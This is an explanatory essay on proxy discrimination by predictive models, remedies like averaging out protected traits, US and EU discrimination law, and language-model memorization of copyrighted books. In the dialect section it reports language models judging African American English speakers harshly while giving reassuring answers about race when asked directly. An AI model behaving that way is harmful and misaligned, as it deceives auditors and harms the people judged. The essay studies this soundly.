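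In the postcode example, the model's average prediction with one flag is 8.4% for members of A and 6.6% for members of B, a gap of 1.8 points, although the true gap is 5. A second flag, perhaps for certain surnames, widens the gap to 2.6 points if it also covers 80% of A and 20% of B and is unrelated to postcode within each group. A third flag of the same kind widens it to 3.3. With enough of these flags, the gap approaches 5 and the ban on using the trait has almost no effect. Each flag also makes the predictions more accurate, so a bank that judges its models by accuracy would add them all.

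Banning the most obvious proxies does little good for the same reason. If the regulator bans postcodes in this example, the two remaining flags still produce a gap of 2.6 points. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a model without access to intuitive proxies will use less intuitive ones, which people are less likely to notice.

They call proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids a trait whose predictive power no neutral data can capture more directly. That is a little too strong, since the model also needs data that reveal the trait and enough examples to learn a possibly small effect, but the risk is higher in such cases. According to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), leaving out the trait is enough if the outcome is statistically independent of it once the permitted data are known. In the formula, $\gamma$ is then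 zero. Adding data on the real causes of default helps by shrinking $\gamma$, while adding data that reveal the trait hurts by raising $\delta$. A variable such as income may do both.

### Race in an X-ray and dialect in a text

Models can find a trait in data where people can't see it. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, which radiologists can't easily do. Their main data were more than 800,000 chest X-rays from three American collections. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient who isn't Black. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

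The networks scored 0.95 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the collection they had trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from the other two. Scores on other scans were lower but still well above chance: 0.91 for hand X-rays, 0.82 to 0.84 for mammograms, and 0.80 to 0.90 for chest CT scans from hospitals outside the training data.

Banerjee and colleagues then tested whether the networks were picking up differences in body size or in how common certain diseases are. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.55, breast density and age together reached 0.61, and patients' diseases reached 0.57 to 0.61. When the researchers removed the information about bone density from the chest X-rays, the networks still scored 0.94 or more. The networks could also recognize race in cropped and noisy images. A hospital therefore wouldn't know what to delete from its X-rays to remove information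 about race.

These networks had been trained to detect race, so the researchers also tested one trained to detect disease. They froze it, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict race. The new layer scored 0.86. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) re-examined this test and concluded that the connection between recognizing patients' characteristics and performing worse for some groups needed further investigation. That caution is justified because the new layer learned from race labels. Its score shows that the disease model contains information about race, but not that the diagnoses depend on that information. The X-ray results establish that the association $\delta$ can be very high, but they don't measure $\gamma$, and the trait influences a prediction only if both are nonzero.

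Banerjee and colleagues were concerned that if a model used race to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist checking its work against the same images would have no way to notice. They said the ability to predict race was not the important issue.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared how language models responded to texts in African American English and in Standard American English, without telling the models the speakers' race. The models matched speakers of African American English to significantly less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect.

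Larger models were no better. Training with human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive, widened the gap between the models' explicit statements about race and their treatment of dialect. An employer who checked such a model by asking it about Black people would have got a reassuring answer that did not reveal how it treated dialect.

The tasks were artificial, and results for the models of 2024 may not hold for those that employers use at the end of 2026. Still, the experiment points to a weakness in the common precaution of removing names and photographs from applications before anyone assesses them. A language model that reads a cover letter still has the applicant's own writing.

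### Averaging the trait out

One remedy is to train the model on the forbidden trait but ignore each applicant's actual trait when making predictions. In the postcode example, the bank trains on both the flag and group membership. Because members of A default at 10% and members of B at 5% wherever they live, the model puts all the weight on the group and none on the postcode. For each applicant, the bank then calculates one prediction as if the applicant belonged to A and another as if the applicant belonged to B, and averages them by the groups' shares of the population. Everyone gets $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5\%$. If the flagged postcodes really did add a percentage point of risk through flooding, the predictions for people who live there would still include that point but not the other three.

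Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this method and illustrated it with data from an American program that profiles unemployed workers. They presented it as an alternative to banning contentious variables such as postcodes and credit scores outright, since a ban also throws away whatever those variables legitimately predict. Lindholm and colleagues, who consider Pope and Sydnor's procedure essentially the same as their own, gave it a general form that works with any statistical model:

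$$h(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d).$$

This formula is the same as the blind model's, except that $P(d)$, the trait's share of the whole population, replaces $P(d \mid x)$, the guess about this particular person.

In an invented insurance portfolio of 589 units of cover and 112 claims, 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers were women. Women claimed more often than men among both smokers and non-smokers.

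| How the insurer treats sex | Claim rate for smokers | Claim rate for non-smokers | Women's share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it | 0.241 (women), 0.167 (men) | 0.214 (women), 0.159 (men) | 53.6% |
| Leaves it out | 0.229 | 0.176 | 47.8% |
| Averages it out | 0.200 | 0.184 | 45.7% |

When the insurer leaves sex out, smokers appear to make 0.053 more claims than non-smokers. When it averages sex out, the difference falls to 0.016, so about 70% of the apparent effect of smoking came from women's higher claim rate. If most smokers had been men, leaving sex out would have hidden part of the risk of smoking, and averaging it out would have raised smokers' premiums.

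The same researchers found the problem in data from a real motor-insurance portfolio, according to Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing*. Standard pricing models would have charged young members of one ethnic minority more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on the price.

### What averaging costs

The bank in the postcode example now predicts a 7.5% default rate for everyone, which is less accurate because borrowers in the flagged postcodes will still default at 9% and the rest at 6%. If a competitor keeps using the blind model, it can offer cheaper loans outside the flagged postcodes and leave the first bank with the riskier borrowers, at an interest rate that doesn't cover their defaults. Insurers call this adverse selection. A rule that bound every lender would prevent this undercutting, so averaging makes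 more sense as a legal requirement than as one company's voluntary choice.

Averaged prices can also add up to the wrong total. In the smoking example, they would cover only 110.77 of the 112 claims. Lindholm and colleagues closed the gap by giving women a weight of 48.3% in the average instead of their actual share of 44.8%. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) instead adjusts the probabilities separately for each permitted profile to make the price insensitive to the trait. In the paper's example, however, the riskiest customers pay more than even the best estimate for men, the costlier group.

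A company also can't average out a trait such as ethnicity if it has never recorded it, and customers may not want to disclose it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* addresses how to estimate these prices when the insurer holds the trait only in a privatized form. Prince and Schwarcz warn that a company may be tempted to use a trait deliberately once it learns how well the trait predicts its costs, and that a US law requiring averaging might face a constitutional challenge for making private companies take account of race.

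An insurer can't average the expected costs of men and women when a group of customers includes only one sex. Lindholm and colleagues imagine an insurer that records whether a customer has a degree from a girls' college. No man has one, so the insurer can't estimate from its data what a man with that degree would cost, and it may have to drop the variable.

Even when it works, averaging doesn't equalize results between groups. If members of one group more often live in houses that flood, they will pay more on average, because flooding itself raises expected claims. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the natural price meets none of the three most popular statistical definitions of fairness between groups. Someone who objects to the unequal results themselves will find this remedy too weak.

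### Prejudiced records

The records so far have shown whether borrowers repaid. If a model learns instead from loan officers' past decisions, those decisions may be prejudiced, and then the trait's "effect" $\gamma$ includes the prejudice. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, tested this case on 2,067,993 American mortgage applications from 2018. Tenev, an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, had real data on ethnicity because federal law requires mortgage lenders to ask for it.

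Lenders had refused 9.5% of Hispanic or Latino applicants. Tenev changed randomly chosen approvals in this group to refusals until the rate doubled, and left all other decisions alone. He then trained XGBoost, a common type of model, on the altered decisions. The inputs included each applicant's credit score, income, debts, state and county, and details of the loan and property, but not ethnicity. Because the planted refusals were random within the group, the model could reproduce them only by estimating from these inputs who was likely to be Hispanic or Latino.

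With a cut-off that refused about 7.2% of all applicants, the model refused 17.3% of Hispanic applicants, not far below the 19.3% in the altered training data. Averaging ethnicity out lowered this to 13.5%. The remaining gap to 9.5% is hard to interpret because the cut-off was matched to the altered data, so the model refused more people overall than the real lenders had. The fall from 17.3% to 13.5% is the fairer measure, since both models refused about the same number of people in total.

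Averaging lowered the model's AUC from 0.776 to 0.770 when it was judged against the prejudiced decisions, but raised it from 0.784 to 0.785 when it was judged against the original ones. Tenev gave no margins of error, so the two methods may be equally accurate on the original decisions. But a bank that measured accuracy only against its own prejudiced records would have counted the model's failure to reproduce the prejudice as a fault.

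Another method, which trains the model to make predictions that aren't associated with ethnicity, reduced the Hispanic refusal rate further, to 10.9%. But it predicted the original decisions less well, with an AUC of only 0.704, and it was the worst at identifying applicants whom lenders had refused.

Tenev then planted the same number of refusals, this time by rejecting applications from the neighborhoods with the highest proportions of Hispanic residents. Leaving out ethnicity failed again, even though the model's only location data was the county and the refusals were planted by census tract, a much smaller area. Another method gave each applicant the better of two predictions, one as Hispanic and one as not. It had done about as well as averaging in the first test, but in this one it left two-thirds of the planted refusals of Hispanic applicants in place.

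The formula shows why. If officers reject everyone in a neighborhood, Hispanic and white applicants there are both rejected, so ethnicity has no separate effect once the location is known. The prejudice is in $\beta$, the postcode's "own" effect, and correcting for ethnicity leaves it there. Averaging over both ethnicity and county worked much better in Tenev's test, but it also discards any legitimate predictive information in the county. Before choosing what to average out, the bank also has to suspect that its officers were judging people by where they lived.

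## How discrimination law treats criteria that no one wrote down

Anyone suing a US bank over a learned proxy has to rely on disparate treatment, disparate impact or both. Disparate treatment requires a decision made because of the protected trait, and perhaps nobody at the bank made one. Disparate impact does not require such a decision, but the bank can offer a justification for the result, and the model's accuracy is an obvious one.

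### What counts as intent

Discrimination can be intentional without being hostile. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles utility that made women pay more into its pension plan because women live longer on average. The utility's statistics were right and it bore women no ill will, but it had treated people differently because of their sex. A bank that gives its model an ethnicity column is in a similar position, even if the weight on that column came from training.

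The claim is much harder to make without a column for race. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), the Supreme Court treated a prosecutor's reason for removing jurors as race-neutral even though it might exclude many Latinos. Justice O'Connor wrote that such a reason is not racial "no matter how closely tied or significantly correlated to race" it may be, unless the jurors were actually removed because of race. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford Law Review Online essay, concludes that courts would probably not count a model's reconstruction of race as a racial classification.

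Knowing that a criterion acts as a proxy for a protected trait may not be enough to establish discriminatory intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favored veterans for government jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Legislators could easily foresee the effect on women, but the Court held that discriminatory intent required them to have acted "because of" that effect, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts often apply the same distinction to civil rights statutes.

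In the earlier example, the bank's postcode flag predicted default only because it revealed ethnicity. If the bank knows this and keeps the flag for its predictive value, it is keeping the flag for what it reveals about ethnicity, even though it seems to be acting in spite of the effect.

The Supreme Court left some room for this argument in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993). It held that firing a man to stop his pension from vesting is not in itself age discrimination, because age and years of service are different. But it said an employer who used pension status to pick out older workers might be liable. If a court applied that reasoning to the bank, the plaintiff would have to prove that the bank knew where the flag's value came from. A bank that never investigated would therefore be safer than one that did.

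### The government's case against Meta

In June 2022 the US government accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of intentionally discriminating in how it showed housing ads. The Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) covers one set of written criteria and two trained systems. The written criteria were options for advertisers. Until 2019, an advertiser could hide a housing ad from all women by setting a switch to "men".

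The first trained system, Lookalike Audiences, took a list of people, such as an advertiser's best customers, and found other Facebook users who resembled them. After an earlier lawsuit, Facebook agreed to stop using sex, age, religious views and zip codes as inputs to the housing version of this tool. Researchers then tried both versions with a list of only men. The old version produced an audience that was 99% male, and the new version's was more than 95% male. The department alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing protected traits from the inputs would not be enough.

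The second trained system chooses which eligible users see an ad, partly by predicting who will click on it. The government tested it with more than 150 ads for real homes in two neighboring New York towns, one more than 60% Black and the other more than 90% white. The government chose an audience of nearby residents, with equal numbers of Black and white users of similar income, age and sex. Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times, disproportionately showing homes in the mostly white town to white users and homes in the mostly Black town to Black users.

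The effects of past discrimination could also persist. People whom advertisers had excluded before 2019 couldn't have clicked on housing ads they never saw, so the system would underestimate their interest.

The department listed five ways in which Meta had intentionally discriminated through ad delivery. Two were actions, feeding the system data related to protected traits and training it on records tainted by the old targeting options. The other three were failures to prevent the system from relying on the traits, to correct its output and to clean up the old data. Under *Feeney*, it is doubtful that failing to fix a known problem amounts to intent. The claim was stronger for ad delivery than for the revised lookalike tool, because the department alleged that Facebook had acknowledged using race and sex as variables in delivery. If so, part of that system used the traits directly rather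 than through proxies.

No court ruled on this theory, because the parties filed a settlement with the complaint. Meta denied all the allegations and disputed that the Fair Housing Act applied to its conduct, according to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing. It paid the maximum penalty of $115,054, about what it earned from advertising every 32 seconds in 2021.

### A remedy based on results

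Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta stopped offering the lookalike tool for housing ads. For ad delivery, where deleting inputs would have achieved little, it agreed to build a Variance Reduction System that compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it.

For each ad, "variance" means

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|,$$

where $D_g$ is group $g$'s share of the times the ad was shown, and $E_g$ is the group's share of all the ads shown to eligible users in the previous 30 days. This isn't what statisticians call variance. If women account for 50% of the eligible audience's ad views but 60% of the views of one housing ad, $V$ is $\frac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.1)$, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the views from women to men to remove the difference.

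Ads on Facebook compete in an automated auction. While a housing ad is running, the system repeatedly measures $V$ and adjusts the ad's bids for particular users to reduce $V$. Meta doesn't keep records of users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and zip codes, which means the remedy depends on the same kind of correlations as the original problem.

The settlement left the targets for later negotiation. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consultancy that served as outside reviewer, found that Meta met all of them between May and August 2024. These are the results for housing ads shown more than 1,000 times:

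| Limit on $V$ | Share of ads that had to meet it | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse calculated these figures from aggregated data that Meta supplied. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by buying 36 pairs of identical ads and declaring one ad in each pair to be a housing ad. The ads were for things like hair products, golf and college courses, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads. In all 18 pairs that tested race, $V$ was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

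That result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers didn't have Meta's value for $E_g$, so they estimated it by averaging the ads that ran with the system on, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The results for a single hair-product ad are more convincing. Black users accounted for 60–65% of its views without the system, 43–44% when the researchers declared it a housing ad, and 55–60% when they declared it a job or credit ad. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to jobs and credit, but the settlement's targets apply only to housing.

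Turning the system on also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. The settlement allows this because it counts views instead of people. If the eligible audience's views were evenly split between men and women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score perfectly.

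The targets also give small and large campaigns equal weight. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of political ads that Meta could exempt the largest 19% of ads, with 78.9% of views, and still meet the target for race at the 10% limit. They had no evidence that Meta did so. They also tried splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so the system's lower reach and higher cost seem to come from its design. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends asking users which ads about economic opportunities they want, instead of relying on a platform's predictions of relevance.

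Ebadolahi described the system as still in use in July 2025. According to a January 2023 announcement by the U.S. Department of Justice, court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026. The settlement does not require Meta to run the system after that. The last compliance report listed on the department's page about the case is from December 2024, but the department last updated the page a month later, so the lack of later reports doesn't show that reporting stopped.

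### The burden, the justification and the alternative

The doctrine of disparate impact does not require proof of intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer required high-school diplomas and test scores that disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no proven connection to the jobs. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Court confirmed that it applies to housing.

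Suppose the bank in the postcode example sells mortgages, which the Fair Housing Act covers, and refuses anyone with a predicted default rate above 8%. It then refuses everyone in the flagged postcodes, or 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The plaintiffs must show that a specific policy causes this disparity, which is easy here but harder when a model has thousands of inputs, unless the court accepts the whole model as the policy.

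The bank must then justify the policy, and it can point out that 9% of borrowers in the flagged postcodes default, compared with 6% elsewhere. The plaintiffs don't win just by showing that the flag has no effect of its own, because the bank can reply that the flag still predicts losses.

The plaintiffs can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the bank's purpose. Averaging out ethnicity, as the last section described, would give everyone the same prediction, 7.5%, so the bank would approve borrowers it considers too risky. A court might well decide that this would cost the bank too much. But if the cause of default were irregular income, recording income would give the bank better predictions and stop it from penalizing reliable borrowers for their address. Sometimes averaging barely reduces accuracy, as in Tenev's mortgage experiment.

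Banks and colleagues argue that AI changes the usual relationship between accuracy and fairness. Barriers in the civil rights era often caused both errors and disparities, so removing them reduced both. A more accurate model may instead increase disparities by detecting existing inequalities more precisely, as the extra flags did in the postcode example. They also note research in which the trade-off between accuracy and fairness was negligible in practice, so a court shouldn't assume that every fairer model is much less accurate.

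Courts would also have to decide which disparity matters. If a model correctly predicts a 10% default rate for members of A and 5% for members of B, a given score indicates the same risk in both groups, but a bank using the model approves the groups at different rates. Equalizing the approval rates would mean accepting riskier borrowers from one group. Existing doctrine gives judges little guidance on whether to compare what the scores mean in each group or the approval rates.

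### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and says he was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday sells software to employers and doesn't hire for them, so he first had to show that discrimination law covers the company.

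In July 2024 a federal court in California provisionally accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because the plaintiff, Mobley, alleged that employers had delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the court wanted to avoid a loophole in liability and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported the agent theory. The court dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, and the case has proceeded mainly on disparate impact.

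On May 16, 2025, the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim, according to a summary of the order by the law firm Fisher Phillips. A release from Wiggins Childs (2026), one of the firms bringing the case, gives March 7, 2026 as the deadline to join. HR Dive reported that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. The California court had taken the opposite view in an earlier case.

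The employment lawyer Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order of March 6, 2026 changed little. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the court ruled on a motion to dismiss in June, again without deciding whether the tools discriminate. After more than three years, the case has mostly clarified who can sue whom. To win, the plaintiffs will need evidence of how the tools treated older applicants across many employers, and Workday and its customers hold most of that data.

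### Federal retreat and state law

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He also told them to reconsider existing cases and consent decrees that relied on it and to explore overriding state protections. The EEOC deleted the guidance on hiring algorithms that it had cited in support of Mobley, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported.

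In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. Only agencies could enforce the rule, because the Supreme Court ended private disparate-impact suits under Title VI in 2001.

In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability. These opinions don't bind courts or repeal the 1991 employment statute, so private plaintiffs such as Mobley can continue their suits, but they need to find and pay for evidence that an agency might otherwise have collected.

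Some states have instead codified disparate impact. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that define it in employment, housing, lending and other areas and specifically address automated hiring tools. The same month, New York wrote disparate impact into its employment discrimination statute. A bank or employer could therefore face state liability for a model that federal agencies would ignore.

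Colorado went further in 2024, passing a law that required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Before the law took effect, the legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027.

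### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

European Union law makes a similar distinction. Under its Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of racial or ethnic origin, and the law allows it only in narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral criterion that puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage, unless the company can show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

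In EU law, using a perfect proxy for a protected characteristic counts as direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. The employer needn't have intended to discriminate. The proxy is perfect because everyone the criterion excludes is a woman, even though most women aren't pregnant at any given time. The US Supreme Court took the opposite view of pregnancy in the 1970s, and Congress changed employment law to overrule it.

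Using an imperfect proxy can also be direct discrimination if a company does it for ethnic reasons. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters on poles at a height of 6 to 7 m in a mostly Roma district, although elsewhere it installed them at about eye level. It said it did this because people were tampering with them. A shopkeeper who wasn't Roma complained. The Court of Justice held that the policy would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents, even though other people lived there too. Otherwise the policy could still be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to justify it.

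A nearly perfect learned proxy falls between these cases. Suppose a housing advertiser in the EU used something like Meta's revised lookalike tool and got an audience that was 95% male. Some women would still see the ad and some men would not, so *Dekker* doesn't clearly apply. A court would probably treat the case as indirect discrimination unless someone had chosen or kept the tool because of sex. The last few percentage points therefore matter, because a company has almost no defence for a criterion that excludes only women, even without proof of intent, while a criterion that also excludes a few men may be lawful if the company can justify it.

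European plaintiffs could rely on the word "kept" when a company discovers a proxy and does nothing, but they would still need to show that the company's reason for keeping it was related to the trait. As in the United States, this would be easiest to show if the company knew that the proxy's predictive value came from the trait.

### Does impact liability lead to group balancing?

Banks and colleagues call disparate impact the main legal framework that can reach disparities a model produces without intent or racial categories, and they worry that the Supreme Court will eliminate it. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Court narrowed the part of the Voting Rights Act that covers discriminatory effects, focusing it on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. The ruling doesn't directly change employment or housing law. Weeks later, however, the Office of Legal Counsel used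 similar reasoning to say that disparate-impact liability should cover only practices likely to reflect intentional discrimination, which would exclude most proxies that models learn.

Critics of disparate-impact law object that it makes companies pay attention to race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black candidates, and the Supreme Court held that discarding them was disparate treatment. Justice Scalia wrote in a concurrence that disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales" by making employers base decisions on racial outcomes. An employer that retrains a hiring model because it selects too few Black applicants could face the same accusation. On this view, the employer may not deliberately correct a model that reconstructs race by accident, even though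 it may use that model to hire.

Meta's system partly supports this objection. It brings each group's share of an ad's viewers closer to its share of the eligible audience, whatever the reason for the difference, and in several tests it narrowed the gap while showing the ad to fewer people in both groups. A company that mainly wants to avoid lawsuits might do the same with hiring or lending, since matching group shares is easier than finding out whether each disparity has a good explanation.

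But companies can respond to disparate-impact claims in other ways. A bank can replace a postcode with income data, which improves its predictions, or average out ethnicity, which gives two applicants with the same permitted data the same score whatever their ethnicity. Scholars disagree about whether US courts would accept methods that use race in training. Banks and colleagues cite Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, who expect courts to treat most such methods as affirmative action, and Pauline Kim, who argues that correcting a model in this way doesn't classify anyone by race. *Ricci* may also be narrower than it looks, because New Haven threw out the results after candidates had spent months preparing, whereas an employer that compares several models before using any of them hasn't taken a result away from anyone.

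A rule that directly banned proxy discrimination would avoid much of the pressure to balance groups, because it would cover learned proxies without requiring equal results. The postcode flag would fail Prince and Schwarcz's test because its weight disappears once ethnicity is added to the model. A charge for real flood risk would pass, even if one group paid it more often. However, somebody would still have to collect or estimate people's ethnicity to run the test.

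## How copyrighted works come to be stored in model weights

A bank's model can infer ethnicity from postcodes because its weights hold a general pattern. A language model's weights can also hold particular texts, precisely enough for the model to reproduce them word for word. No file in the model contains these texts, and the developer may not know which ones the model can reproduce.

### How predicting the next word becomes reciting

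A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In training, the loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over a passage of $L$ tokens, the losses add up to

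$$-\log p_1 - \log p_2 - \dots - \log p_L = -\log(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_L).$$

The product in brackets is the probability that the model will write the whole passage when given the text before it. Lowering the loss on a passage therefore makes the model more likely to recite it, even if nobody intended this.

Training pushes a language model toward the frequencies in its data, just as it pushed the bank's model toward the officers' actual approval rates. The phrase "she opened the" has thousands of different continuations in the data, so the loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability among them. But 30 consecutive words of a novel usually have only one continuation in the data, and the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability close to 1. With enough weights and training, a model could learn to recite nearly all of its training data. Real models have too few weights for that,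 so most of what they learn has to be useful for many texts.

A model is more likely to memorize a passage that is repeated in its training data, because each copy moves the weights in the same direction again. Larger models can store more details that help predict only one text. Distinctive wording probably makes memorization more likely too, since few other texts continue an unusual name or phrase differently. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes research that links memorization to how often a text occurs in the data, to duplicates and to the model's capacity. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) adds the size of the dataset. Researchers still can't fully explain why a model memorizes one text and not another.

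### Measuring memorization

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, define memorization for lawyers. A model has memorized a piece of training data if one can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets the model to output such a copy. Regurgitation is when the model outputs one, whatever the user intended. Under these definitions, memorization happens during training, and extraction is one way to detect it.

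The standard test of memorization gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, or about 37 words. A single attempt gives only a yes or a no, so the probability of the exact continuation is more informative. Researchers who have the weights can calculate this without generating any text, by running the model over the real passage and multiplying the probabilities it gives the tokens in the continuation.

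Small differences per token matter a great deal. If the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, the passage appears with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, or about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token it appears with probability $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, or about 0.5% of the time. But a user can try again. If the passage has probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the probability of getting it at least once in $n$ attempts is

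$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For the passage at 0.9 per token, about 134 attempts give an even chance.

A correct continuation doesn't always show memorization, because some text is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. They compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data with 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended, which it couldn't have memorized. When prompted for the next 10 tokens, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match of that length is much better evidence of memorization.

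### Books in open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can calculate these probabilities. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) did so for 14 models and 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers, including Meta, had used for training. The researchers picked half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

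The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, prompting the model with 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, nothing in those books came close to the threshold.

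Most models had memorized little of most books. On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages from Books3. But that average includes a few books that the model had memorized almost completely, among them George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. This table compares the Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta:

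| Model | Harry Potter, passages with probability of at least 1% | Harry Potter, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% of the book | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The developers had trained all three models on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data was clearly not enough for a model to memorize it. Larger models generally memorized more, but size doesn't fully explain the differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other developers, who haven't disclosed whether they used Books3, had memorized about 4% and 6%. Repetition of a passage outside the book probably matters as well. The seven largest models in the study had memorized the same two passages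 of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that appear all over the internet.

This test requires someone to supply half the book to get the other half. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover the whole Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, a standard method that follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The program fed the model's output back to it and inserted the next chapter number whenever the output stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

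Other books are stored in the weights, but most of their text would take too many attempts to extract. In the 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer Brown novel that Llama 3.1 70B couldn't have memorized. The most probable passage of Brown's own prose in the newer book had a probability of about $10^{-21}$, and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* was more probable than that. But producing a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for 95% confidence, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted within 100,000 attempts.

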